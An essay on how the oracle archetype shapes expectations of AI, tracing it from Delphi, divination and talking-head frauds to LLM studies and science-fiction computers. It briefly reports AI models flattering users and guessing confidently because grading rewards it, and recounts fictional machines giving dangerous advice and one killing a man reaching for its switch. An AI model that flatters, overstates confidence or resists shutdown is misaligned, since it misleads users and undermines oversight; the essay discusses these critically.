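# How the Oracle Archetype Shapes Public and User Expectations of AI Systems

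## What does it mean to treat an AI as an oracle?

An oracle is a person, object or procedure that people consult for answers they cannot find on their own. The best-known was the priestess at Delphi in ancient Greece. The Ram Shalaka, which draws on a 16th-century Hindu scripture, is a procedure. Its users hold a question in mind and put a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid. A fixed counting rule then leads them to a verse, which they take as the answer. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari describe the practice in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) and compare it with how people now bring hard questions to chatbots.

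The oracle archetype is the pattern these cases share, and it has four parts. Someone asks a question. The source is opaque, so nobody can follow how it arrives at the answer. The answer carries authority, so the person treats it as something to act on, whereas they would treat a friend's view as one opinion among several. And people believe the source has knowledge beyond any human's. A source that lacks one of these parts is a different kind of figure. A doctor answers with authority, but the patient can ask for reasons, and nobody thinks the doctor knows more than a human could. A slot machine is as opaque as the Ram Shalaka, but people don't ask it questions.

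Keane and Tewari think two of the parts are connected. Random procedures make an oracle's answers look disinterested, and because no one can explain how chance produced a fitting reply, the reply seems to come from beyond human limits. They argue that opacity likewise helps give AI authority, since even its designers cannot fully trace how it works. This argument from resemblance is a good reason to look for an effect on users, but only experiments can show whether there is one.

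The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies people who turn to LLMs as all-knowing authorities on personal questions. Oracle use, in this sense, means asking an AI for a judgment, interpretation, decision or personal message when the user could have asked for help in working it out. For example, a user might ask "Does this text mean that she is upset?" instead of asking for several ways to read the text. The AI's reply can be oracular too. If a user asks "Should I do a PhD?", the response is oracular if the model advises them to do one, with or without good evidence, but not if it only sets out facts about PhD programmes.

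LLMs resemble older oracles only in part. Cheng and colleagues argue that consulting an oracle was valuable largely because the person asking had to frame the question and then make sense of a vague reply. Even a coin toss can help in this way, since disappointment at the result shows people what they already wanted. An LLM's answer is specific and immediate, and it often leans towards what the user seems to prefer, so the user has less thinking to do.

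### Tools, genies and companions

With a tool, the user makes the judgments, knows what the output is for and can usually check it. People value a companion for the relationship, whether or not it answers anything. A genie carries out wishes, which Arbital's *Oracle* describes as pursuing a series of limited goals that the user sets. The term "genie" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* sorts possible advanced AIs into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his definition of an oracle as an AI that only answers questions.

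One chatbot can fill all of these roles in an evening by shortening an email, booking a train, keeping someone company and then telling them whether to leave their job. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the oracle as a role that users give a system, often without noticing, and that overlaps with the others. The genie role is growing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes substantial progress on AI agents that carry out longer tasks with less human oversight.

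Bostrom's use of "oracle" follows a technical tradition in which the word does not imply wisdom. He counts even a pocket calculator as an oracle, with superhuman ability in its narrow field. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined "Oracle AI" as a safety measure, because a superintelligent system might be easier to control if it could act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. The definition restricts what the system may do and does not cover whether anyone should believe its answers.

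Alan Turing's oracle machine, from 1939, has even less in common with the oracle at Delphi. It is an imaginary computer that can send one kind of question to a black box and get the correct answer in a single step. For instance, the box might report whether any given program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can determine in every case. Mathematicians use the device to study what else would be computable if that one problem were solved. They define the oracle's answers as correct, so nobody has to take them on trust.

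### Where the picture comes from

An oracle framing is any name, description, image or interface that presents an AI as an oracle. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington launched Ask Delphi, an online system that answered moral questions. It received 3 million queries in a few weeks. The technology site The Verge argued that the name encouraged people to see the system as an inscrutable source of superior knowledge. The designers said they had not meant it as a moral authority and worried that users would treat it as one. The traffic shows that people were curious, but it can't show the name's effect because no one ran the same system under a more neutral name. Keane's *Are you there, AI?* (University of Michigan, 2023) discusses products that go further, called "godbots", which are chatbots that give moral advice, in some cases in the voice of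 Krishna or Jesus.

A system with a plain name can still behave like an oracle. Cheng and colleagues point out that LLMs give confident, specific answers, tend not to express uncertainty, and tend to fill in what a vague question leaves out, where a person would ask what was meant.

Users may also come to see AI as an oracle without any prompting from marketing. In the University of Michigan's *Worshiping at the altar of AI*, Keane traces part of AI's authority to a general human tendency to project intentions and deep thoughts onto anything that appears to use language. A lifetime of films about talking computers can also lead users to this view.

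It is hard to separate the effects of how an AI is described, how it behaves and what users already believe about it. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants discussed a personal decision with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human. Both partners were LLMs, but the "human" one had instructions to play a person, so it also talked differently. Participants made more oracle requests to the partner labelled as AI, and either the label or the conduct could be the reason. A three-week trial that the same researchers reanalysed isolates the effect of behaviour better, because it randomly assigned people to a flattering, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. It showed a small effect, with oracle requests making up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, against 4.4% for the balanced one.

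### Over-trust, deference and hidden knowledge

Seeing AI as an oracle might have several effects on a person that are easily confused. Over-trust is having more confidence in a system than its reliability on the task warrants. Deference is accepting an answer because of its source, without weighing the reasons for it. Hidden-knowledge attribution is believing that an AI knows secrets, the future or a person's inner life beyond what its data could support.

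Deference, over-trust and belief that an AI is clairvoyant can each occur alone. A driver who follows a good route planner without thinking defers to it, but may not over-trust it and surely doesn't think it is clairvoyant. A student who believes a chatbot is right 95% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, over-trusts it even if she checks every answer. A man may be convinced that a chatbot knows his wife's hidden feelings and still ignore its advice.

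When a bank defers to an algorithm's forecast about a loan applicant, the forecast affects the applicant whether or not he believes it. University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI* presents a 2026 book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who likens today's computer scientists to ancient oracles because their predictions help decide who gets a loan, a job or an organ transplant.

Over-trust, deference and the belief that an AI has access to hidden things each require different evidence. A survey in which people say they trust chatbots can't establish over-trust unless someone also measures how reliable the chatbots are. An experiment in which people switch to the AI's answer shows that the answer influenced them, but they may have been convinced by its explanation rather than deferring to the AI. Neither result shows whether people think the AI has access to hidden things.

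### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM is first trained to predict text. During this pretraining, developers adjust its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next in a very large body of writing. To answer a question, it generates one such piece, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process, rather than looking the answer up in a stored record. Further training, much of it guided by human ratings, teaches it to respond as an assistant. Many recent models also do extra computation before they reply.

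Calling a language model "autocomplete" understates what it can do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) remark in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that producing text one word at a time means little in itself, since human speakers do the same. They attribute hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, to what a predictor can and cannot learn. When they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, its three attempts were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

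Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, so a model learns them very well. A birthday follows no pattern. If the date appears once in the training text, or never, nothing marks it out from the 364 wrong ones, and the model can produce a wrong date in perfect prose. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make this precise by turning the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and erroneous according to the probability the model gives them. For a model fresh from pretraining they prove that

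err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements the classifier missorts when given an even mix of valid and erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which is usually small at this stage. For unknown birthdays the classifier can do little better than a coin toss, so err_iiv is near one half and the model is wrong nearly every time. It also follows that, in a stylised setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

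Later training reduces the problem in some ways but adds to it in others. Most tests of LLMs give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and "I don't know" would score higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The assured tone that makes a model sound like an oracle therefore comes partly from how people grade it.

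Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no LLM can avoid it on all inputs, whereas OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because under the proof's definition any departure from the true answer is a hallucination, including "I don't know." There is also evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so the practical difficulty is getting models to express that uncertainty in their answers.

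Many assistants now search the web for facts that their training missed. The model writes its own queries and combines the pages it receives with what it learned in training. Searching usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 1,000 prompts and found that GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. On the prompts where each model chose to search, searching raised GPT's average factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, but Claude's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29.

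Search also makes the AI less opaque, at least in principle, because users can open the pages it cites, but few do, according to Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *Verified Misguidance*. They checked 761,495 citations from ten models and found that 30.6% distorted the cited page and 27.1% pointed to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Their questions came from fields where expertise matters and companies have something to sell, so the rates may be lower for everyday queries. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar problem in AI-written research reports, where the links nearly always worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages often didn't support the claims. Citations that users don't open may make an answer seem more authoritative without making it more reliable.

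### Appropriate reliance

Since LLMs are often right and sometimes wrong, believing every answer and doubting every answer are both poor policies. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. If an AI gives 100 answers and 80 are right, the ideal user accepts exactly those 80. A user who accepts all 100 also accepts 20 errors, while one who rejects the 20 wrong answers and 30 of the right ones avoids every error but keeps only 50 right answers.

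A user who accepts every answer an AI gives doesn't necessarily trust it too much. She may know that it is right 80% of the time and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this as compliance, however accurate the results, because the user hasn't distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Which of the two users does better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accepting an answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, the suspicious user does better (20 × 1.5 = 30). *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of community health workers in India. A worker who rejects correct advice falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who accepts wrong advice may give a patient the wrong dose.

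Researchers often measure reliance by recording a person's answer before and after the AI gives advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the possible outcomes.

| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the answer | Person changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

People can trust an AI too little or too much. In the question-answering contests in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped by the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

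All of this assumes that questions have correct answers, but many that people bring to an oracle, such as whether to leave a partner or change careers, do not. Nobody could sort 100 replies to such questions into 80 right and 20 wrong. Researchers can still observe whether someone asked for a verdict or for help in thinking, which is why Cheng and colleagues count requests and don't score the advice.

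## Why did people believe oracles and talking heads?

For about a thousand years, people travelled to Delphi in Greece to put questions to the god Apollo. A priestess called the Pythia gave his answers. Not all of her visitors were gullible. In Greek tradition, one king tested seven oracles before relying on any of them, and ancient writers explained in detail how fraudulent oracles worked. *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) suggests that most human societies, and perhaps all, have practised divination, which means seeking hidden information by supernatural means. A weakness peculiar to the ancient Greeks would therefore explain very few of these cases.

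### A day at Delphi

The Pythia took questions on only nine days a year, one in each month outside winter. Chalke Festival's *Delphi*, a chapter by the historian Michael Scott, reconstructs one of these days. At dawn the Pythia bathed in a spring and burned laurel leaves and barley meal, while priests sprinkled cold water on a goat. A shudder meant that Apollo was willing to answer, and the priests then sacrificed the goat on the altar outside to let everyone know.

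The visitors then queued by rank. Delphians went first, followed by Greeks whose city or tribe belonged to the sanctuary's governing council, then other Greeks, then foreigners. Delphi could also reward its friends by letting them go to the front of their group, and lots settled the rest of the order. Everyone paid a fee. In 402 BC Delphi agreed to charge Phaselis, a city in Asia Minor, seven drachmas and two obols for a question from the city and four obols for one from a private citizen. Four obols was about two days' pay for an Athenian juror, and the visitor also had to pay for the journey and an animal to sacrifice, and lost earnings while away.

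What happened inside the temple is much less clear. Ancient writers disagree about whether the visitor faced the Pythia or sat in another room, and none explains whether the priests wrote down her words, interpreted them or made them up. The popular image of a woman raving over fumes comes from late sources. Diodorus, in the first century BC, is the first to mention a chasm beneath her, and Plutarch, who served as a priest at Delphi about a century later, insisted that she did not rave. Plutarch also described the Pythia of his day as a woman from a poor peasant home with no special knowledge or talent. Her ignorance probably helped her reputation, because people could not attribute a good answer to her own knowledge.

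Writers often recorded the Pythia's answers long after the event and shaped them to suit a story. Herbert Parke and Donald Wormell, who catalogued the known responses in 1956, concluded that hardly any are certainly authentic. The famous riddling replies are therefore better evidence of how Greeks expected an oracle to talk than of what the Pythia said.

### Croesus and the great empire

The best-known of these stories is about Croesus, who ruled Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, in the sixth century BC. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (translated 1920), Croesus was thinking of attacking Persia and first tested which oracles were reliable. He sent messengers to seven of them, with orders to wait until the hundredth day after leaving Sardis, his capital, and then ask what the king was doing. On that day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid,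 because he thought nobody could guess it. The Pythia replied in verse that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb's flesh, with bronze beneath it and bronze above.

Croesus's test had merits, since the question had one right answer, the oracles had no ordinary way to find it out, and all of them were asked on the same day. But the record of the test is weak. Herodotus, writing about a century later, says that nobody reported the other oracles' answers, except that Croesus thought the shrine of Amphiaraus had also told him the truth. Delphi also stood to gain from a story in which it outdid famous rivals.

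Croesus had evidence that two oracles could report a fact about the present, but even a perfect test result would not have justified relying on them to decide whether to start a war. In Herodotus's account, both oracles told him that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia, and advised him to ally with the strongest Greeks. Croesus was delighted and sent the people of Delphi more gifts. He assumed the oracles meant the empire of Cyrus of Persia, but his attack led to the destruction of his own.

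Croesus later sent messengers to complain. According to Herodotus, the Pythia replied that he should have asked which empire the god meant. She also said that Croesus was being punished for a murder an ancestor had committed five generations earlier, and that Apollo could not overrule the Fates, though he had delayed the fall of Sardis by three years. She added that Croesus had misunderstood a later answer about a mule, which referred to Cyrus because his parents came from different peoples. Croesus accepted that the fault was his and not the god's.

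The answer about the empire may be less ambiguous than its reputation suggests. Read with the advice to find allies, it points fairly clearly to a Persian defeat, since that advice would be pointless if the attack were going to fail. On that reading, Delphi was wrong, and the ambiguity was useful only afterwards, to people who wanted to defend the oracle.

### Heads that answer questions

Visitors to a temple oracle had to go through priests, come on set days and wait their turn. In stories about talking heads, one person owns the oracle and can consult it at any time. The oldest of these heads came from someone wise or gifted. In Greek myth, frenzied women tear the singer Orpheus apart, and his head floats to the island of Lesbos, where it gives oracles. In Norse myth, the god Odin preserves the severed head of Mimir with herbs and charms, and it tells him hidden things.

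In medieval European accounts, the talking heads were made of metal and belonged to scholars. The English monk William of Malmesbury wrote the earliest known account in about 1125. It is about Gerbert of Aurillac, a French mathematician who became Pope Sylvester II in 999 and died in 1003. Gerbert had learned astronomy and arithmetic in Spain. According to William, he also stole a book of secrets from a Muslim teacher there and made a pact with the devil to escape. In his account, Gerbert later cast a head when the planets were in the right positions. It spoke only when asked a question, and answered yes or no.

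Gerbert asked the head whether he would be pope, and it answered yes. He asked whether he would die before he sang mass in Jerusalem, and it answered no. He had no plans to go to Jerusalem, so he saw no hurry to repent. But a church in Rome was also called Jerusalem, and the pope sang mass there on three Sundays a year. Gerbert fell ill as he prepared for one of these masses, consulted the head again and realised that he was dying. As with Croesus, the answer had two possible meanings, and he chose the comfortable one.

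William knew that readers might not believe him. He remarked that common people like to accuse great scholars of dealing with the devil, but he dismissed the doubt because he had read that Gerbert came to a shameful end. But Gerbert's reputation as a sorcerer goes back to a polemic of about 1085, written some eighty years after his death to discredit the papacy.

Similar legends grew up around other scholars after their deaths. They seem to have attached to people whose learning was real but hard for others to follow. Robert Grosseteste, a bishop who wrote on optics, died in 1253. In about 1390 the poet John Gower wrote that Grosseteste had worked for seven years on a brass head and lost it through half a minute's neglect. Albertus Magnus, a German theologian and naturalist who died in 1280, was said to have built a speaking statue that his student Thomas Aquinas smashed, either because he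 thought it was the devil's work or because it wouldn't stop talking. The talking head attributed to Roger Bacon, an English friar interested in experiment who died in about 1292, is famous largely because of a comedy that Robert Greene wrote three centuries later.

In Greene's play *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay* (about 1590), Bacon spends seven years on a brass head meant to give him great knowledge and help him surround England with a wall of brass. When he goes to sleep, exhausted, he leaves his servant Miles to listen. The head says "Time is", then "Time was", and Miles thinks neither remark is worth waking his master for. It then says "Time is past", and a hand with a hammer destroys it before anyone has asked it anything. The joke depends on everyone having assumed that the head knew something, though the audience never learns whether it did.

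The phonetician Massimo Pettorino argues in *The history of talking heads* that some of the machines existed. He thinks Gerbert built a statue in which steam from boiling water produced a high sound for yes and a low one for no, and that Albertus used a hidden channel to carry his own voice to a metal head in his cell. Both devices are possible. But for Albertus's device, Pettorino relies on a design that the Jesuit Athanasius Kircher published almost four centuries after Albertus lived, and the earliest witness he names is a 15th-century bishop. The design also fits the legend badly, because Albertus complains in the story that Aquinas has destroyed thirty years of work, and a pipe should not have taken that long to build.

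### Tubes and hidden speakers

There is better evidence for fraud in the Roman Empire. In the second century AD, a man named Alexander set up an oracle at Abonoteichus, on the Black Sea coast, for a new god called Glycon, who took the form of a snake with a human-looking head. Lucian's *Alexander* (translated 1925) describes how it worked. Visitors handed in questions on sealed scrolls. Alexander melted the wax with a hot needle, read the question, resealed the scroll and returned it, apparently unopened, with an answer. For rich clients, an assistant outside spoke through a tube of joined cranes' windpipes that ran through the snake's head, so that the god seemed to answer in person.

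Alexander charged one drachma and two obols per question, about two days' wages for a labourer, and Lucian puts his income at 70,000 to 80,000 drachmas a year. If that is right, he sold more than 50,000 answers a year. He had agents in Rome who told him in advance what important clients wanted to know. When a question was politically dangerous, he kept the scroll, so the client who had written it had to stay on good terms with him.

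Lucian despised Alexander and wrote to amuse, so his details may be unreliable. Coins and statues confirm that the cult existed, but not that the god had a speaking tube. A third-century Christian attack on heresies, usually attributed to Hippolytus, describes a similar trick, in which a magician spoke through a crane's windpipe into a wax skull. He then heaped hot coals around the skull to melt it and destroy the evidence.

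Lucian tells several stories about what happened when Alexander was wrong. A Roman governor named Severianus asked about invading Armenia, and the god promised him victory. He invaded, and the enemy destroyed his army. Alexander then replaced the prophecy in his records with one that warned against the campaign. At other times, his clients explained away his mistakes for him. Rutilianus, a senior Roman official, asked who should teach his young son, and the god named Pythagoras and Homer. The boy died a few days later. Alexander had no explanation, but Rutilianus reasoned that since both teachers had been dead for centuries, the god must have foreseen that the boy would soon be studying with them in the underworld.

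During a great plague, Alexander sent out a line of verse for people to write over their doors as protection. Lucian reports that the houses with the verse suffered worst. He says this may have been chance, but suggests that the occupants might have trusted the verse and stopped taking precautions. His explanation is only a conjecture, since nobody counted the houses, but it is an early description of over-trust causing harm.

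Both the cult and the trick survived exposure, and the cult outlived Alexander by at least a century. In Kircher's design of 1650, a spiral tube would have carried sounds from a public square to the mouth of a statue indoors, including passers-by talking and dogs barking. In the same century Thomas Irson showed the king of England a wooden head that answered questions in any language. According to a note in the English edition of Lucian, it made a great impression until someone caught an accomplice with a speaking tube in the next room. By 1883 a wooden talking head was a fairground attraction. Pettorino describes how the showman held a lit match to its mouth and the flame wavered, because a hidden person was speaking and breathing into a pipe inside the frame.

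By then paying customers could enjoy a talking head without thinking that it knew anything, and novelists had long since noticed the difference between enjoying one and believing it. In the second part of *Don Quixote* (1615), a gentleman in Barcelona entertains his guests with an enchanted bronze head, and Cervantes soon reveals that the man's nephew is answering through a tube from the room below. E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Automata" (1814) is more unsettling because he never explains the trick. Two friends, Lewis and Ferdinand, visit the Talking Turk, a mechanical figure whose cryptic answers tend to be accurate. They go as sceptics, certain that a person is involved somehow. Then the Turk gives Ferdinand a prophecy about a singer he once admired and has kept secret, and they can't find out how it could have known about her. Lewis wonders whether the people who consult the Turk are,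 in some way, answering their own questions.

### Why wrong answers did so little damage

Lewis's guess is close to what researchers say about real diviners. Hong (2025), in *Divination*, collects examples of answers that the client has to complete. Among the Bunyoro of Uganda, a diviner identifying a sorcerer might speak of a tall dark man living to the north. The client would think of a neighbour who fitted and then credit the diviner with naming him. Psychologists call a related tendency the Barnum effect, in which people tend to accept a vague or trivial statement about their personality as accurate when they think someone has produced it for them by a systematic procedure.

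Many predictions were plainly right or wrong, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Guesses about the sex of an unborn child, for example, are right about half the time. Hong and a colleague examined such predictions in Chinese historical texts, from oracle bones to local gazetteers, and found that about 90% were correct. People could produce this figure simply by passing on successes more often than failures. Suppose diviners make 100 predictions and 50 come true. If people write down all 50 successes but only one failure in nine, the record will contain 50 successes and about six failures, a success rate of 90%.

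Someone who reads such records will overrate the method, even if her own experience is accurate. If she has seen ten predictions, five of them correct, and has heard about ten more, nine of them correct, then fourteen out of twenty seem to have come true. Hong and Henrich built a mathematical model of a population in which people learn from one another this way, to work out when they would overrate divination. The Chinese texts show that the written record was skewed, which could sustain belief according to the model, but neither the texts nor the model measures what readers of those texts believed.

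People also learn from what others do. A farmer who sees his neighbours consult a diviner may reasonably infer that they think it works, and give their opinion some weight. Hong notes that copying others is generally a good rule, especially when what they do is expensive. Delphi's fee and the journey there discouraged trivial questions, and they also made each traveller's visit a visible endorsement of the oracle. It is plausible but unproven that the expense also made the travellers themselves more inclined to believe the answer.

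A client might still suspect the diviner of lying. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer addresses this worry in *Why divination?* (2020). Most information comes from people with interests of their own, and listeners discount it accordingly. In many forms of divination, however, the answer seems to come from a process the diviner doesn't control, such as the fall of lots or the cracks in a heated bone. Boyer calls this "ostensive detachment" and argues that it gives divination an advantage over ordinary testimony. This works even if the process is unreliable, as long as nobody with a stake in the result appears to have interfered. Keane and Tewari make a similar argument about random oracles and extend it to AI.

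Delphi partly fits this theory. A goat would not shudder on command, although Plutarch recalls that the priests once drenched a reluctant one until it did, and that the Pythia's voice then sounded harsh and wrong. But the Pythia, who spoke the answers, was human, and Greek writers told stories of people bribing her. Plutarch seems to emphasize her simplicity to answer that suspicion.

The poison oracle of the Azande, in central Africa, shows several of these features. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among them in the 1920s, described it in a 1937 book. The operator gave poison to a chicken and asked the oracle a question, stating which answer the bird's death would mean. To confirm the result, he gave poison to a second chicken and reversed the terms, so that if death had meant yes the first time, survival meant yes the second. The procedure often failed this check because the two results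 contradicted each other.

The Azande noticed the contradictions and had explanations for them. Someone might have gathered the wrong kind of poison, the operator might have broken a taboo, or a witch might have interfered. Each explanation made sense to people who already believed in witches and taboos, and each blamed a particular consultation rather than the oracle. Evans-Pritchard argued that the Azande reasoned well within their beliefs, but that those beliefs gave them no reason to doubt the oracle itself. The Pythia's reply to Croesus and Rutilianus's defence of the god who had just failed him follow the same pattern.

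Protecting a belief this way is sometimes reasonable. A cook whose cake fails to rise blames the oven or the flour before she doubts that baking powder works, and she is right to. Her case differs from that of people who trusted oracles because baking powder usually works, and a count of both successes and failures would show it.

### What consultation was good for

Many anthropologists reject this line of explanation. Martin Holbraad has objected that if divination is a technique for gaining information, it is "an astonishingly bad one", and that it would be better to ask what else people were doing when they consulted an oracle.

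One answer is that people used oracles to settle disputes. Suppose that cattle are dying in a village and two families blame each other. Both would rather have a verdict than a feud, but neither will accept the opinion of an elder who is related to the other side. If the oracle names a culprit, everyone can adopt its version of events, because everyone expects the others to do the same. This is the second half of Boyer's theory, which holds that divination gives most of the people involved a version they have reason to agree on and lose little by accepting. Mercier and Boyer, in *Truth-making institutions*, group divination with oaths, ordeals, judicial torture and trial by jury, all of which societies have used to establish an official account of what happened.

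Consultation also spread responsibility. A king who went to war on Apollo's advice shared the blame with the god if he lost. Boyer, in *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, sees the same motive in modern politicians who claim that science has dictated their decisions. He argues that, like diviners, they present a choice as if nobody had made it, to escape responsibility and avoid conflict.

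Some visitors may not have come mainly for the answer. *Athens and Delphi in the Classical Period* (Bowden, 2020) studies the official delegations that Athens sent to Delphi and argues that historians have read them too politically. The delegates arrived at what was in effect a religious festival, with sacrifices and shared meals. They mainly wanted to keep the city on good terms with Apollo, which they could do whatever the Pythia said.

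An oracle could also improve a decision by making people think. Cheng and colleagues argue that the value lay in framing the question and interpreting the reply, and the *Histories* contains a good example. As the Persians advanced on Athens in 480 BC, the Pythia told the Athenians that a wooden wall would save them. Some took this to mean the old thorn hedge around the Acropolis, but the politician Themistocles argued that it meant the fleet. The assembly agreed with him, and the Athenians won the sea battle at Salamis. Their answer was as obscure as the one given to Croesus, but they debated it in public, whereas he settled on the first meaning that pleased him. Herodotus knew how both wars had ended when he wrote about them, so the comparison can't prove that debate made the difference.

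Accuracy still mattered alongside these benefits. Croesus would have had no reason to test the oracles if he had only wanted to share the blame, and Alexander would not have bothered to rewrite his records if his clients hadn't cared whether he was right. Hong argues that people consulted diviners mainly because they wanted to know things, and that the social benefits depended on this. Two feuding families, for example, will accept an oracle's verdict only if enough people think it can find the culprit.

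The settlement is also easy to accept only for people the oracle doesn't accuse. Boyer writes in his own summary that "almost all participants" lose little by agreeing. The exception is the man whose neighbours now hold him responsible for the dead cattle, and it matters a great deal to him whether the oracle was right.

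## How did science fiction turn the oracle into a computer?

Older stories explained an all-knowing voice with a god, a devil or a man behind a speaking tube. From the 1940s, science fiction writers could use a computer, which might plausibly answer anything without supernatural help if it held every record and combined them fast enough. The danger also changed. Alexander's clients risked getting a false answer, but people in these stories come to harm even though the computers are nearly always right.

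L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900) still belongs to the older kind. Dorothy, who wants to go home to Kansas, enters a throne room and finds an enormous head with no body, which asks who she is and why she has come. The wizard refuses to help until she and her friends have killed a witch. When they return, her dog knocks over a screen and exposes a little old man from Omaha. He made the head out of paper, moved its eyes and mouth with a thread, and threw his voice. He complains that people keep asking him for things that can't be done.

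The Scarecrow asks the wizard for brains. The wizard tells him he doesn't need any, because knowledge comes from experience, but the Scarecrow insists. So the wizard fills his head with bran, pins and needles, and the Scarecrow goes away feeling wise, even though he has just heard the wizard confess to being a fraud.

### Machines that hold all the facts

In Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946), every home has a "logic", a screen with a keyboard that connects to a central store of records. People use it to make calls, check the weather and look things up. Then a factory fault gives one logic, Joe, the ability to work out things nobody has recorded, and Joe offers this service on everyone's screen. A man who asks how to get rid of his wife gets a recipe for a poison that kills only blondes, and other people ask how to rob a bank. The advice is dangerous because it works. The engineers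 can't shut the system down because the whole economy runs on it, so the narrator, a repairman, has to find Joe and unplug it. He keeps it in his cellar and is still tempted to turn it on.

Multivac, a giant computer in a series of stories by Isaac Asimov, knows facts about the world as Joe does, but it also knows about people. In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), nearly every adult has given it a full account of their life, and in return anyone can ask it for personal advice. The government uses the same data to forecast crimes and their probabilities, so that the police can act before the crimes happen. When the forecasts point to a crime that the officials don't understand, they put a man who has planned nothing under house arrest. His teenage son asks Multivac how to help his father, follows its directions and comes close to destroying it. An official then asks Multivac what it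 wants for itself, which nobody has thought to do before, and it answers that it wants to die.

In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story of about a page, engineers link the computers of 96 billion planets and ask the new machine whether there is a God, a question no single computer could answer. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God," which is true only because they built it. When a man leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him.

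### Getting the question right

Most of these stories assume that a question has one correct answer, that the machine has it or can get it, and that the only hard part is asking properly. The last assumption is central to Asimov's "Jokester" (1956). Multivac can answer almost anything, but few people know what to ask, so society depends on a handful of "Grand Masters" with a gift for good questions. When one of them asks where jokes come from, the answer puts an end to humour.

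In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), two drunk technicians bet on whether humanity can ever reverse entropy, the gradual loss of the universe's usable energy. They ask the computer Multivac, which replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Over trillions of years, people ask its successors the same question and get the same reply. After the stars have gone out and nobody is left to hear, the last computer works out the answer and demonstrates it by saying "Let there be light". For nearly the whole story, the machine admits that it doesn't know, which real language models have had little incentive to do. But Asimov still assumes that there is an answer and that enough data would reveal it.

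Douglas Adams made fun of this in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (a radio series in 1978 and a novel in 1979). Superior beings build a computer, Deep Thought, to find the answer to life, the universe and everything. Two philosophers protest that it will put them out of work, and demand "rigidly defined areas of doubt and uncertainty". Deep Thought points out that they can make a good living by arguing in public about what it will say. After seven and a half million years it announces that the answer is 42. It has checked thoroughly, and suggests that the beings never knew what the question was. They commission an even larger computer, the Earth, to find the question, but a construction crew demolishes it five minutes before it finishes.

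The joke works because Deep Thought meets every expectation of an oracle. Its answer is definite and nobody in the story can show that it is wrong, but it is useless because the people who asked had mistaken being puzzled for having a question.

The Pythia's reply to Croesus shows that blaming the question is much older than computers. Her prophecy was obscure, whereas the fictional computers give exact replies to careless questions, but in both cases the person who asked is blamed for the bad outcome. A user who blames a chatbot's mistake on a badly worded prompt does the same. The user is sometimes right, but this explanation protects the chatbot's reputation even when the wording wasn't at fault.

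### A computer that mostly works

The ship's computer in *Star Trek* (from 1966) causes the least trouble of these machines. A crew member says "Computer", asks a question and immediately hears a factual answer drawn from the ship's library and sensors. The captain then decides what to do. Although the crew take its facts as settled, they seldom ask it for a judgment, so it is closer to a very good reference library than to Delphi.

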